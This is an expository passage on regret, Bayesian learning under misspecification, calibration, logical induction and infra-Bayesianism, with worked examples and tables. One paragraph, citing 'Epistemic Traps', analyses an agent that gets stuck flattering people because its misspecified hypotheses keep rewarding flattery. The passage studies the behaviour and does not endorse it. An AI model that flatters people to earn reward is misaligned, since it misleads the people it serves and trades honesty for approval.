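The chooser learns nothing about which state is actual when C is added, and she doesn't take C. Someone who controls the menu could therefore steer her by adding options that he knows she will refuse. She might reply that choosing B now means missing a gain of 12 in the first state, up from 5 before. That is a good reply if she cares about the shortfall itself, for example because her employer will judge her against the best available option. If she only wants high payoffs, it is hard to see why C should matter.

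Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, show a similar reversal with a delivery robot that has dropped its cupcakes and must continue, go back or pay to check for damage. The rule picks checking, but it switches to continuing if they add an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. They also point out that an added option can cause a reversal only if it is strictly the best in at least one state, as C is in the first.

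Adding C does not reverse the order of A and B for a chooser with a prior, even if she minimizes expected regret. If the first state has probability p, adding C raises the expected regret of both A and B by 7p. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves).

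Randomizing doesn't remove the dependence on the menu. With only A and B available, the best mixture takes A with probability 0.45. When C is added, the best mixture takes B with probability 0.48 and C otherwise, and never takes A.

Halpern and Leung propose a rule between the two standards. The chooser keeps several probability distributions and multiplies the expected regret under each one by a weight, which is its likelihood relative to that of the best-fitting distribution. In their example, a robot considers two hypotheses, that one of its 1,000 cupcakes is broken or that ten are. With no evidence, both have weight 1 and the robot checks the cupcakes. If it learns that the first 100 are intact, the weight on the second hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret from continuing is then about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. If a stable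 process generates the evidence, the weights eventually concentrate on the distribution closest to that process, and the rule approaches expected utility maximization. Until then, adding an option can reverse the choice.

### The comparator class as a menu

Cumulative regret is measured against a comparator class instead of a menu, and adding a comparator can change which strategy has the smallest worst-case regret. Cover's two-day game shows this. When the comparators were "always say rain" and "always say dry", the best strategy was to toss a coin on the first day and then predict that the second day's weather would be the same as the first's. Suppose the class also includes "say rain, then dry", and a second strategy says "rain" with probability 0.75 on the first day. On the second day, this strategy tosses a coin if the first day was wet and says "dry" if it was dry.

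| Strategy | Worst regret, two comparators | Worst regret, three comparators |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, then predict a repeat | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The second strategy | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The preferred strategy changes even though the forecaster could already have used any of these strategies, including the new comparator. So the objection also applies to exact minimax regret. But the forecaster chooses her comparators, whereas a menu consists of whatever options exist. Once she has fixed the comparator class, new options don't change the benchmark, so her ranking of any two strategies stays the same.

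But this makes her violate P2. Suppose two strategies have regrets of 3 and 2 if the spring is wet, and equal regrets if it is dry. If the shared regret is 1, she prefers the second strategy. If it is 5, both strategies have the same worst case and she is indifferent. Under P2, her preference should not depend on the shared result. Minimax regret with a fixed benchmark involves the same trade-off as the rule that maximizes the worst expected utility over a set of distributions. Halpern and Leung show that the latter rule does not depend on the menu but violates their independence axiom, which is related to P2. They also show that one-shot minimax regret depends on the menu but satisfies independence if the menu changes along with the acts.

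The objection has less force against no-regret learners that don't compute the exact minimax strategy. Under Hedge, the ratio between the probabilities of following Ada and Ben depends only on their own losses and the learning rate. At a given rate, adding Carla therefore never changes which of the two the forecaster is more likely to follow, though it can change the forecast if Carla agrees with the less favoured one. Adding a fourth adviser, however bad, raises the regret bound over 1,000 days only from 23 to 26. In the one-shot problem, there is no limit on how much an added option can raise the worst-case regret.

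### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on what Bayesianism is for

In 2014 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt posted a defence of non-Bayesian statistics on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He said it was deliberately one-sided, and that he had argued for a balance of methods in an earlier essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied in the comments.

Steinhardt thought coherence was a weak demand. He would rather have beliefs that correspond to reality than beliefs that are merely consistent with each other, and he compared worrying about Dutch books to telling a trader with a profitable program to check first that no subset of its trades loses money. Online learning seemed to him to offer much more. A person who bets on horses after hearing a billion other people's choices can do almost as well as the best of them, without any model of the races. She only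 has to assume that someone in the class is good. The corresponding Bayesian assumption, that the prior generated the data, is rarely true, so he concluded that when Bayesian methods work well they must depend on some other assumption that nobody has made explicit. (The log-loss bound supplies one candidate, that some hypothesis with a reasonable prior weight predicts well, whether or not it is true.)

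Yudkowsky replied that Steinhardt had mistaken what Bayesianism was for. He saw it as a background standard, not a toolbox of algorithms that should beat other algorithms. When a non-Bayesian method works, he thought, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Steinhardt had challenged Bayesians to recover a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, from a set of linear measurements, which a standard non-Bayesian method does easily. Yudkowsky said he would probably use that method too, and saw it as an efficient way to find an answer that Bayesian theory defines. In his view, refuting the theory would take a case where it gives the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. Steinhardt answered that a theory of reasoning should help people find a good rule, and that a theorem covering every undominated rule also covers many terrible ones.

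The mathematics of regret partly supports both of them. Under log loss, the explanation Yudkowsky expected exists, because Hedge with a learning rate of 1 is Bayes' rule. It is harder to find for right-or-wrong forecasts, where learning slowly and randomizing can greatly reduce regret and even the least-favourable prior doesn't single out a strategy. In *vae's shortform*, a critic's summary of Yudkowsky's views, vae says he holds that randomness helps only against an adversary clever enough to predict the agent. That exception covers the worst-case guarantee. The remaining dispute is over how often a forecaster should plan for such an adversary, when a better prior would be enough to forecast ordinary weather.

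Yudkowsky restated his position in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, which argues that a path can be optimal even if no practical algorithm finds it. *Against strong bayesianism* objects that an ideal Bayesian simulates every possible universe, which is so different from thinking that we should not expect to learn much about thinking from it. One commenter defended the ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, the theoretical engine of maximum efficiency. Its equations do not by themselves improve a car engine, but a designer can still use the ideal as a target.

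*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* asks why coherence should matter more than getting closer to the truth as data accumulate, or than having stated probabilities match the frequencies. It notes that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, is not the Bayesian answer for any prior whose probabilities sum to 1. A Bayesian commenter replied that a very spread-out prior comes close enough, and that requiring methods to be Bayesian usefully narrows an otherwise unlimited choice. The two participants in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* eventually agreed on a joint statement that frequentism describes algorithms people can run and that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. They still disagreed about how much it matters to allow beliefs that are not probabilities.

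### Calibrated forecasts without a prior

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced 0.7, and similarly for every other probability she uses. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian gives probability 1 to her own long-run calibration. But if her prior is wrong, she can be certain of this and still be miscalibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster without a prior can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes.

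The forecaster has to randomize. If an adversary can predict her forecast, it can make it rain exactly when she announces less than 0.5. The frequency of rain is then 1 on days with forecasts below 0.5 and 0 on the others, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. As with Hedge, the guarantee requires the adversary to settle each day's weather before her random draw.

Sergiu Hart used von Neumann's minimax theorem to give a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated against any adversary. Suppose she may announce only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the adversary, who sets the probability of rain each day, must reveal it before she speaks. She rounds that probability to the nearest tenth. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to her calibration error (the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by how often she used each forecast). Chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(11/T)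 on average over T days, which is about 0.05 for 1,000 days. By the minimax theorem, some randomized method guarantees the same bound on expected error, about 0.10, even when the adversary reveals nothing. With a finer grid and more days, the bound approaches zero.

Calibration can also be expressed as a regret guarantee. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1. If it rained on 40% of the days for which the forecaster announced 0.7, she would have done better by replacing each of those forecasts with 0.4. She is calibrated when no such replacement would have reduced her average loss by much. Calibrated forecasts also reduce the disadvantage, described earlier, of having no prior. On the days with a forecast of 0.7, the neighbour who takes whatever act is best at that probability does about as well as he would have done by taking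 the single act that turned out best for those days.

But a calibrated forecast may contain very little information. If wet and dry days alternate, announcing 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Foster and Vohra's theorem also means that a good calibration record does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Alvaro Sandroni later proved more generally that if a test uses finitely many days of data and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also pass it with high probability on every sequence.

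### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues extended the idea to mathematical claims in 2016. Their reasoner assigns prices between 0 and 1 to logical sentences, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7", and revises them each day as a theorem prover produces more proofs. The price buys a ticket worth 1 if the sentence is true. Since nobody can compute which sentences are logical truths, the reasoner cannot satisfy the usual standard of coherence.

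"Logical Induction" replaces the ordinary Dutch book standard, which forbids any sure loss, with a weaker one. A trader is a reasonably fast program that decides each day how many tickets to buy or sell at the reasoner's current prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it, though it may lose some money to each trader before it learns.

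Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard. It lists all the traders, limits how much each can lose, and gives those further down the list less money. Each day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders could make almost no profit. The budgets serve much the same purpose as the starting weights in Hedge. A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* calls the method frequentist because it pits many "experts" against one another without requiring any of them to be rational.

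This standard is demanding. Suppose a fast program can print an endless list of theorems whose proofs are very long. A trader could buy tickets on these theorems whenever their price is below 0.9, waiting for earlier tickets to pay before buying many more. If the prices kept falling below 0.9, the trader's gains would have no limit. To resist such exploitation, the prices along the list must approach 1, even if the proofs arrive much later. By similar arguments, resisting exploitation also requires each sentence's price to converge and the limiting prices to be coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms.

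All these results concern the long run. The program is far too slow for practical use, and in general we cannot compute how long its prices take to settle. If we could, a program could use the settled prices to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is impossible. The theorem therefore places almost no constraint on the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

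### Regret and the problem of induction

David Hume argued that we cannot justify expecting past patterns to continue. Pointing out that they have continued so far would assume what we are trying to prove. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used regret bounds to answer him, most fully in a 2019 book. His argument has two steps:

1. A meta-inductivist (someone who predicts by weighting the available prediction methods according to their past success) will do almost as well in the long run as the best of them, whatever the world is like.
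2. So far, methods that project past patterns into the future have done better than their rivals, so she should now favour them.

Step 1 is the no-regret theorem for a finite class, and its proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. Step 2 relies on the record, but Schurz thinks step 1 has already justified learning from the record in this way, so the argument is not circular. He proves that meta-induction is optimal among the methods available to her, but not that it will succeed. She will follow a fortune-teller if the fortune-teller has the best record, and even the best available method may be no better than guessing.

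Tom Sterkenburg examined the argument in two papers and concluded that it comes close to justifying induction, with some qualifications. The argument has to assume that we can identify the inductive method and that this method has been clearly more successful than its rivals. It also justifies only continuing to use induction for now, since the weights could shift tomorrow. His main challenge is that people keep inventing new methods, so Schurz needs a guarantee for a growing class of methods, while the usual theorem fixes the class at the start.

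Hedge can handle methods that arrive partway through, with a moderately larger bound on regret. For the days before a method arrives, the learner assigns it her own expected loss. If the i-th method to arrive has a starting weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights sum to at most 1, and the usual proof bounds her regret against each method from the day it arrived. With a suitable learning rate, her regret over 1,000 days is at most 68 against each of the first 100 methods, compared with at most 48 if all 100 had been available from the start. The bound is useless against a method that arrives in the last two months, because she could not make more than 68 errors in that time anyway.

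## When none of the hypotheses is true

Schurz's meta-inductivist needs only one method that predicts well. Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume more than this, that one of the learner's hypotheses is the process that produces the data. A set of hypotheses is realizable if it meets this condition and misspecified otherwise. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that the condition almost never holds in practice and that collecting more data generally doesn't help. Accumulating evidence reduces the influence of a poor prior if the true hypothesis is in the set, but it can't give a positive probability to a hypothesis that is missing.

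### Why the true process is usually missing

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, if only because the world performs far more computation than the agent can. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a logical obstacle as well. The world contains the agent, so an agent with an exact model of the world could look up its own next action and do something else, which would make the model wrong.

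Other learners cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other picks moves with fixed probabilities. Both adjust their play in response to past moves, so both assumptions are false. Each could consider a larger set of strategies that includes ones that learn, but a strategy that does well against everything in that set may itself lie outside it. The search for a natural set that contains such a strategy is known as the grain of truth problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem as still open despite some recent progress.

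### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the data are independent draws from a fixed process that isn't among the hypotheses. The relative entropy from the process to a hypothesis is the hypothesis's average extra log loss per observation, compared with the true probabilities. Each observation changes the log posterior odds between two hypotheses by the difference in their log losses. Over many observations, these differences add up in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that if there are finitely many hypotheses, each with positive prior probability, and one is strictly nearest to the process in relative entropy, the posterior concentrates on that one. Jewson traces the general result to work by Robert Berk in 1966.

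The hypothesis nearest the truth can lead to poor decisions. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, independently, and the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of rain is 0.55 and that it is 0.05.

| Chance of rain under the hypothesis | Extra log loss per day | Best act under the hypothesis | Errors in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.13 | say "rain" | 700 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | say "dry" | 300 |

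Both hypotheses are off by 0.25, but log loss heavily penalises near-certain forecasts when they are wrong, so the second hypothesis loses 3 nats on every wet day. After 30 days, nine of them wet, a forecaster who began with even odds favours the first hypothesis by about 360 to 1. From then on she says "rain" almost every evening and is wrong on 70% of days.

Her log loss is still guaranteed to stay within 0.69 nats of either hypothesis's, but this decision requires a guarantee about errors. Running Hedge on the rules "always say rain" and "always say dry" would limit her expected errors to about 319.

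Statisticians have reached nearly the same remedy starting from Bayesian inference. Jewson presents the posterior as the solution to an optimization problem. The learner chooses weights to minimize the hypotheses' average log loss on the data plus the relative entropy from the prior. This problem doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, and it still makes sense if the learner replaces log loss with the loss she cares about. The solution is then the prior multiplied by e^(−loss) and rescaled, which gives the weights that Hedge uses. If the forecaster counts the errors that each hypothesis would have led her to make, her weight moves to the hypothesis with the 0.05 chance of rain. She then has to choose a learning rate herself, because errors, unlike log probabilities, have no natural scale.

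A misspecified posterior can also be too narrow. Suppose the weather changes only every ten days, but the forecaster treats the days as independent. After 1,000 days she has the equivalent of only 100 independent observations, so her posterior for the chance of rain is about a third as wide as it should be. In this case a learning rate of 0.1 corrects the width exactly. Jewson notes that when several quantities are unknown, a single learning rate cannot in general give all their posteriors the right width.

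When an agent's actions affect which data it sees, the nearest hypothesis can also depend on what the agent does. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that can either flatter or speak plainly. Under each of its hypotheses, the chances of reward for flattery and for plain speaking add up to 100%. Suppose flattery actually earns a reward 60% of the time and plain speaking 80%. If the agent always flatters, the nearest hypothesis puts flattery at 60% and plain speaking at 40%, so the agent keeps flattering. If it always speaks plainly, the nearest hypothesis puts plain speaking at 80% and flattery at 20%, so it never starts flattering.

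### A regression that goes wrong

With a rich set of hypotheses, the posterior may take very long to reach the one nearest the truth, or may never reach it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with an ordinary regression problem. The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 inputs, where Y is actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The Bayesian learner averages over linear models that use the first p inputs, for every p up to 50, and all the models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

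The data break that assumption in a way that looks harmless. A coin toss decides whether each data point is "easy". At an easy point, all the inputs and Y are 0, so the point lies exactly on the line the learner should find. At the other points, the noise has variance 0.05. The learner's set still contains a model that combines the correct formula with a noise variance of 0.025, the average over both kinds of point. Of the models in the set, this one is nearest to the true distribution in relative entropy and also has the smallest squared error.

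Even so, the posterior moved towards models with more and more inputs. The learner's predictions were poor, and much worse than its posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform, the same method worked extremely well, and the additional inputs did no harm.

The failure comes from averaging. The complicated formulas all predict something close to 0 at the easy points but disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide at the others, which fits the data better than any single model with uniform noise can. So the mixture achieves a lower log loss than the best model in the set by using formulas that predict Y badly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone interested only in log loss can use standard Bayes without worry.

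Their repair, SafeBayes, lowers the learning rate. It tries a range of rates from 1 down to 1/256 and, for each one, adds up the log loss the learner would expect at each step if it forecast with a single model drawn from its posterior. It keeps the rate with the smallest total. This expected loss is the one called h in the exact account of regret, where m was the mixture's own loss. The usual Bayesian approach chooses the rate by m, which here picks a rate close to 1 and fails. Minimizing h works better because it penalizes mixtures of models that disagree.

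SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as standard Bayes needs when the noise level is the same at every point. That is as good as one could hope for, since half of its data points were nearly uninformative. In a version of the problem with polynomial curves and 100 data points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a nasty example on purpose, and they leave open how often real data behave like this.

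A lower rate helps only with this kind of failure. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated, the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions. A lower rate also doesn't restore calibration if the nearest hypothesis is miscalibrated. In the two-hypothesis rain example, with a rate of 0.1, the forecaster would take ten times as long to settle on the 0.55 hypothesis and would then still be wrong on 70% of days.

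### Bayesians and regret minimizers in one market

Easley and colleagues study a market in which the two kinds of learner bet against each other. One of several states occurs each day, independently and with fixed probabilities. Each state has an asset that pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. For example, if the states are rain and dry weather, the assets are a rain ticket and a dry ticket. Every investor divides her whole wealth among the assets each day. Total wealth is 1 and there is one unit of each asset, so an asset's price is the total amount investors spend on it.

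Suppose Dana and Emil each hold half the wealth. Dana puts 70% of hers into rain tickets, Emil puts in 80% of his, and both put the rest into dry tickets. A rain ticket costs 0.75 and a dry ticket costs 0.25. Dana's share of the wealth falls to 0.47 if it rains and rises to 0.60 if it stays dry.

When it rains, the ratio of Dana's wealth to Emil's is multiplied by 0.7/0.8. The price doesn't appear, because both of them paid it. On a dry day the factor is 0.3/0.2. So if we treat each investor's split as a probability forecast and score it by log loss, the logarithm of the wealth ratio is the difference between their total losses. The best fixed split in hindsight is the same for both, which gives

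ln(Dana's wealth / Emil's wealth) = Emil's regret − Dana's regret + ln(starting ratio)

If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, Dana ends up with about 17 times as much as Emil.

An investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible on average should therefore bet her beliefs, putting into each asset a fraction of her wealth equal to her probability for the corresponding state. Easley and colleagues define survival as keeping one's share of the wealth above some positive constant, and prove that an investor survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. A no-regret investor can fail this test. If one investor has regret ln T and another has 2 ln T, both are no-regret, but the first ends up T times as rich as the second.

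| Investor | Regret after T days, with two states |
|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | about 0.5 on average |
| Bayesian with finitely many hypotheses, one of them true | bounded |
| Bayesian with a continuum of hypotheses | about ½ ln T |
| No-regret learner using the best known methods | at most of order ln T |
| No-regret learner using gradient descent | at most of order √T |
| Bayesian with finitely many hypotheses, none of them true | proportional to T |

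(Someone who knows the true probabilities still has some regret because the frequencies that occur differ slightly from the probabilities, and the best split in hindsight exploits the difference.)

A Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth therefore drives out every learner whose regret keeps growing, however slowly, though this can take a long time. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and an investor who spreads her prior evenly over all chances between 0 and 1 competes with a rival who knows that chance. If they start with equal wealth, she typically has about 1/17 of her rival's wealth after 1,000 days and about 1/530 after a million. By contrast, a Bayesian with two equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, always has at least half of that rival's wealth.

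The result reverses if the Bayesian's list omits the truth. Her bets converge to the nearest hypothesis, and she loses a constant amount of log wealth per day from then on. Every no-regret learner then drives her out. This can happen even if her hypotheses surround the truth. If the chance of rain is 0.7 and her hypotheses are 0.6 and 0.8, an even mixture would be exactly right. But the posterior converges to 0.6, which is slightly nearer in relative entropy, and she then loses about 22 nats every 1,000 days.

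Small errors take longer to matter. If the nearest hypothesis is off by ε, the Bayesian loses at least 2ε² nats a day. With an error of one percentage point, that can be as little as one nat in 5,000 days. By Easley and colleagues' formula for estimating survival, she could hold more than half the wealth for up to about 52,000 days against a learner with regret ln T, or about 25 million against one with regret √T.

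Even a Bayesian who has the true hypothesis can fail if she updates carelessly. Easley and colleagues consider a learner who, at each step, either gives the new observation slightly too much weight and her earlier conclusions slightly too little, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average out to zero, but they compound. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original, so old evidence gradually fades. With errors of 10%, an observation typically loses half its weight in about 140 days, and with errors of 1%, in about 14,000. Her posterior never converges, and any learner that does converge to the truth drives her out. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and with very small errors the damage could be negligible for a very long time.

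In their simulations the chance of rain, in effect, was 0.7. A Bayesian with the hypotheses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 competed for a million rounds with a no-regret learner that chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. That learner used UCB, a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the run, the no-regret learner held almost everything almost all the time. When both considered 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the Bayesian drove out the no-regret learner. Two Bayesians who both had the true hypothesis, one with three hypotheses in all and the other with four, coexisted. (With uniform priors, the log-loss formula implies that they end up with 4/7 and 3/7 of the wealth.)

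The first of these runs is weaker evidence about methods of learning than it seems, since the no-regret learner had the truth among its options and the Bayesian didn't. The theorem gives a fairer comparison, because it allows a no-regret learner that starts with no list. But it also assumes that the days are independent with fixed probabilities, so the best fixed split is the best anyone can do. If wet and dry days alternate instead, a Bayesian who thinks that each day differs from the last with probability 0.9 is still wrong about the process, since the true probability is 1, but she loses only about 0.11 nats a day. The best fixed split loses 0.69. In ten days she gains a factor of more than 300 on a learner who only matches that split. So the no-regret learner wins in the original market, where days are independent, because its comparator class happens to contain the right rule.

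### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

Another common standard for a learner with a set of hypotheses is that, under each hypothesis, the learner's average regret against the best policy for that hypothesis goes to zero as its lifetime grows. Matolcsi shows that a learner can meet this standard even for a broad set of hypotheses and still not behave sensibly in a world outside the set.

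Suppose an agent can either keep a coin or throw it away each day, and throwing it away never achieves anything. Under all the agent's hypotheses, each day's weather is an independent draw, with probabilities that may depend on that day's action. The agent throws away a coin every day as long as the weather has alternated between dry and wet, starting with dry. After the first break in the pattern, it keeps every coin. Under each hypothesis the pattern soon breaks and the agent wastes at most 2.2 coins on average, so it has learned the class. But if the weather always alternates, none of the hypotheses is true, and the agent throws away a coin every day for ever.

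If alternation is added to the hypotheses, other sequences cause the same problem. The agent could consider every process that a machine with finitely many internal states can produce, and its rule could still waste coins for as long as it rains on exactly the days whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). No finite machine produces that sequence, so every hypothesis makes it extremely unlikely. Matolcsi stresses that the danger comes from strings that are natural in the real world but look like impossible coincidences to the agent, not from random strings, which the real world is just as unlikely to produce as the hypotheses are.

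He grants that the rule is contrived, and it is hard to see why anyone would build an agent that follows it. But the guarantee permits it, while the no-regret guarantee rules it out. An agent running Hedge on "always keep" and "always throw away" would soon stop wasting coins, however unlikely the sequence of weather.

A Bayesian agent that picks the best policy under its prior avoids this mistake if it is certain that its actions don't affect the weather, and if some hypothesis gives every finite record a positive probability. It then never throws away a coin, since keeping it is better whatever happens. But the agent can make the mistake if it gives some probability to its actions affecting the weather.

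In Matolcsi's example, the agent also loses something on every wet day. At first it finds no connection between coins and weather. Then the sequence of wet and dry days spells out a message in Morse code, saying that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that if it throws away a coin every day until a certain date, a long dry spell will follow. The agent's prior gives a fair amount of weight to hypotheses in which such messages are true, and very little to any other explanation of Morse code in the weather, so it throws away the coins. The dry spell doesn't come, and a new message appears with an apology and a later date. The failed promise has ruled out one hypothesis, but the new message fits another that hasn't been ruled out. Depending on the prior, the agent can keep throwing away coins for a substantial part of its life, even though none of its hypotheses involves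 an irreversible mistake.

An agent with a more natural prior might not be misled this way. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predictors that use Solomonoff's prior over programs. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, such a predictor eventually gives those bits probability close to 1, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. He reported that nobody knew whether this extends to even-numbered bits that are random with a fixed bias. The theorem covers only prediction, and he was unsure whether an agent choosing actions with the same prior would be safe from the messages.

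### Hypotheses that leave some things open

People can learn that a stove burns without having a theory of the rest of the kitchen. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed as part of research on AI alignment, tries to capture this kind of learning by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns to each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached to them. The usual definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members.

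The agent rates each act by its lowest expected payoff over the credal set and chooses the act with the highest rating. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and has no further opinion. She will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and will sell one for 0.7 or more. At prices in between, she prefers not to trade. She therefore rejects the Dutch book argument's assumption that a person has one price for both buying and selling.

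If the credal set contains a single distribution, the lowest expected payoff is just the expected payoff, and the agent chooses as a Bayesian does. It can also put prior weights on several such hypotheses and update them by Bayes' rule. If the set instead contains every distribution, nature can do anything, as in the regret setting, and the agent guards against the worst outcome. But the benchmark is the payoff that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis was true, rather than the best comparator in hindsight. When the set contains every distribution, the agent has nothing to learn, and that payoff may be very low.

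Updating each distribution in a credal set by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the chance of sun tomorrow is 1/3, and the other 2/3 is divided between rain and snow in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 1 on sun or snow, and another pays 1 on rain or snow. The second is worth 2/3 for certain, while the first may be worth only 1/3, so the agent chooses the second. It then learns that it will not snow. After it updates each distribution, the chance of sun is at least 1/3, but the chance of rain could be 0. The agent now prefers the first ticket, although it had planned to keep the second if there was no snow.

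The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by including what each ticket would have paid if it had snowed. The distributions that make rain unlikely are the ones that made snow likely, and the agent adds the value of the snow payoff to the ticket's rating as a constant. The second ticket still rates 2/3 and the first 1/3, so the agent sticks to its plan.

### Learning which guarantee holds

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that must learn which of its partial hypotheses is true. In each round the agent picks an action, nature picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees an outcome. Nature may change its choice from round to round and may respond to the agent's past actions. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities work well for describing how objects move when the robot pushes them. The people in the house are much less predictable,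 but a set of distributions can cover their behavior without a theory of what they will do.

The agent's regret under a true hypothesis after T rounds is T times the best average payoff that hypothesis lets it guarantee, minus what it earned. More than one hypothesis can be true. For example, if an action always pays at least 0.4 on average, the hypothesis that it pays at least 0.3 is also true. An agent with low regret under every true hypothesis therefore does about as well as the strongest of their guarantees.

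The estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the agent's estimates serve as prices. If a hypothesis is true and the estimates lie far outside its set, its bettor profits on average. The method sets prices that keep the total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting forever. This limits the total error against a true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the limit grows with ln N, much as it does for Bayes' rule.

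An estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still mislead the agent. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees that an action pays at least 0.7, and the action actually pays 0.8, but the agent keeps estimating 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist to the market, who profits whenever the estimates are too high.

The resulting bounds on regret grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, in two families of problems. In one, the agent moves between finitely many states and nature partly determines how it moves; the best earlier bound there grew like T^(2/3). The method is too slow to run on realistic problems. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for one special case, in which the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball and the hypotheses are linear constraints. They proved a T^(2/3) bound for it mostly by themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T. Small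 changes to this case, such as letting the outcomes fill a many-dimensional triangle instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard, so the changed versions probably have no fast algorithm.

Kosoy and Pathak note that, with finitely many actions, a no-regret learner that sees only the results of its own actions also has low infra-Bayesian regret. This holds because the best single action in hindsight earns, on average, at least as much as the best guarantee. Infra-Bayesian methods add the most when there are too many actions for this approach, or when one action affects what later actions can achieve.

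### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. As a check, they gave it a single distribution in each of four problems with two slot machines, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In another test, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change in any way each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it earns 0.3 less per round than it could have, while an agent that always plays the first machine earns 0.5 less. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would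 also choose the second machine.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps playing the second machine even if the first pays more round after round. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary might be making the first machine look attractive to exploit a switch. But a no-regret learner can switch safely because, by Seldin's bound, it finishes 1,000 rounds at most about 53 behind the better machine, whatever the adversary does. If the first machine always pays 0.7 and the second 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent finishes those rounds 300 behind.

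Another test included rare disasters. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. (The published regrets imply a chance of 1% and runs of 100 rounds.) The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for both cases.

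| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, it plays the worse machine almost every time. The test also rather favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian's prior has to be very wrong before it matters. A Bayesian who knows which machine pays more will avoid that machine unless she puts the chance of a risky world below about 4%.

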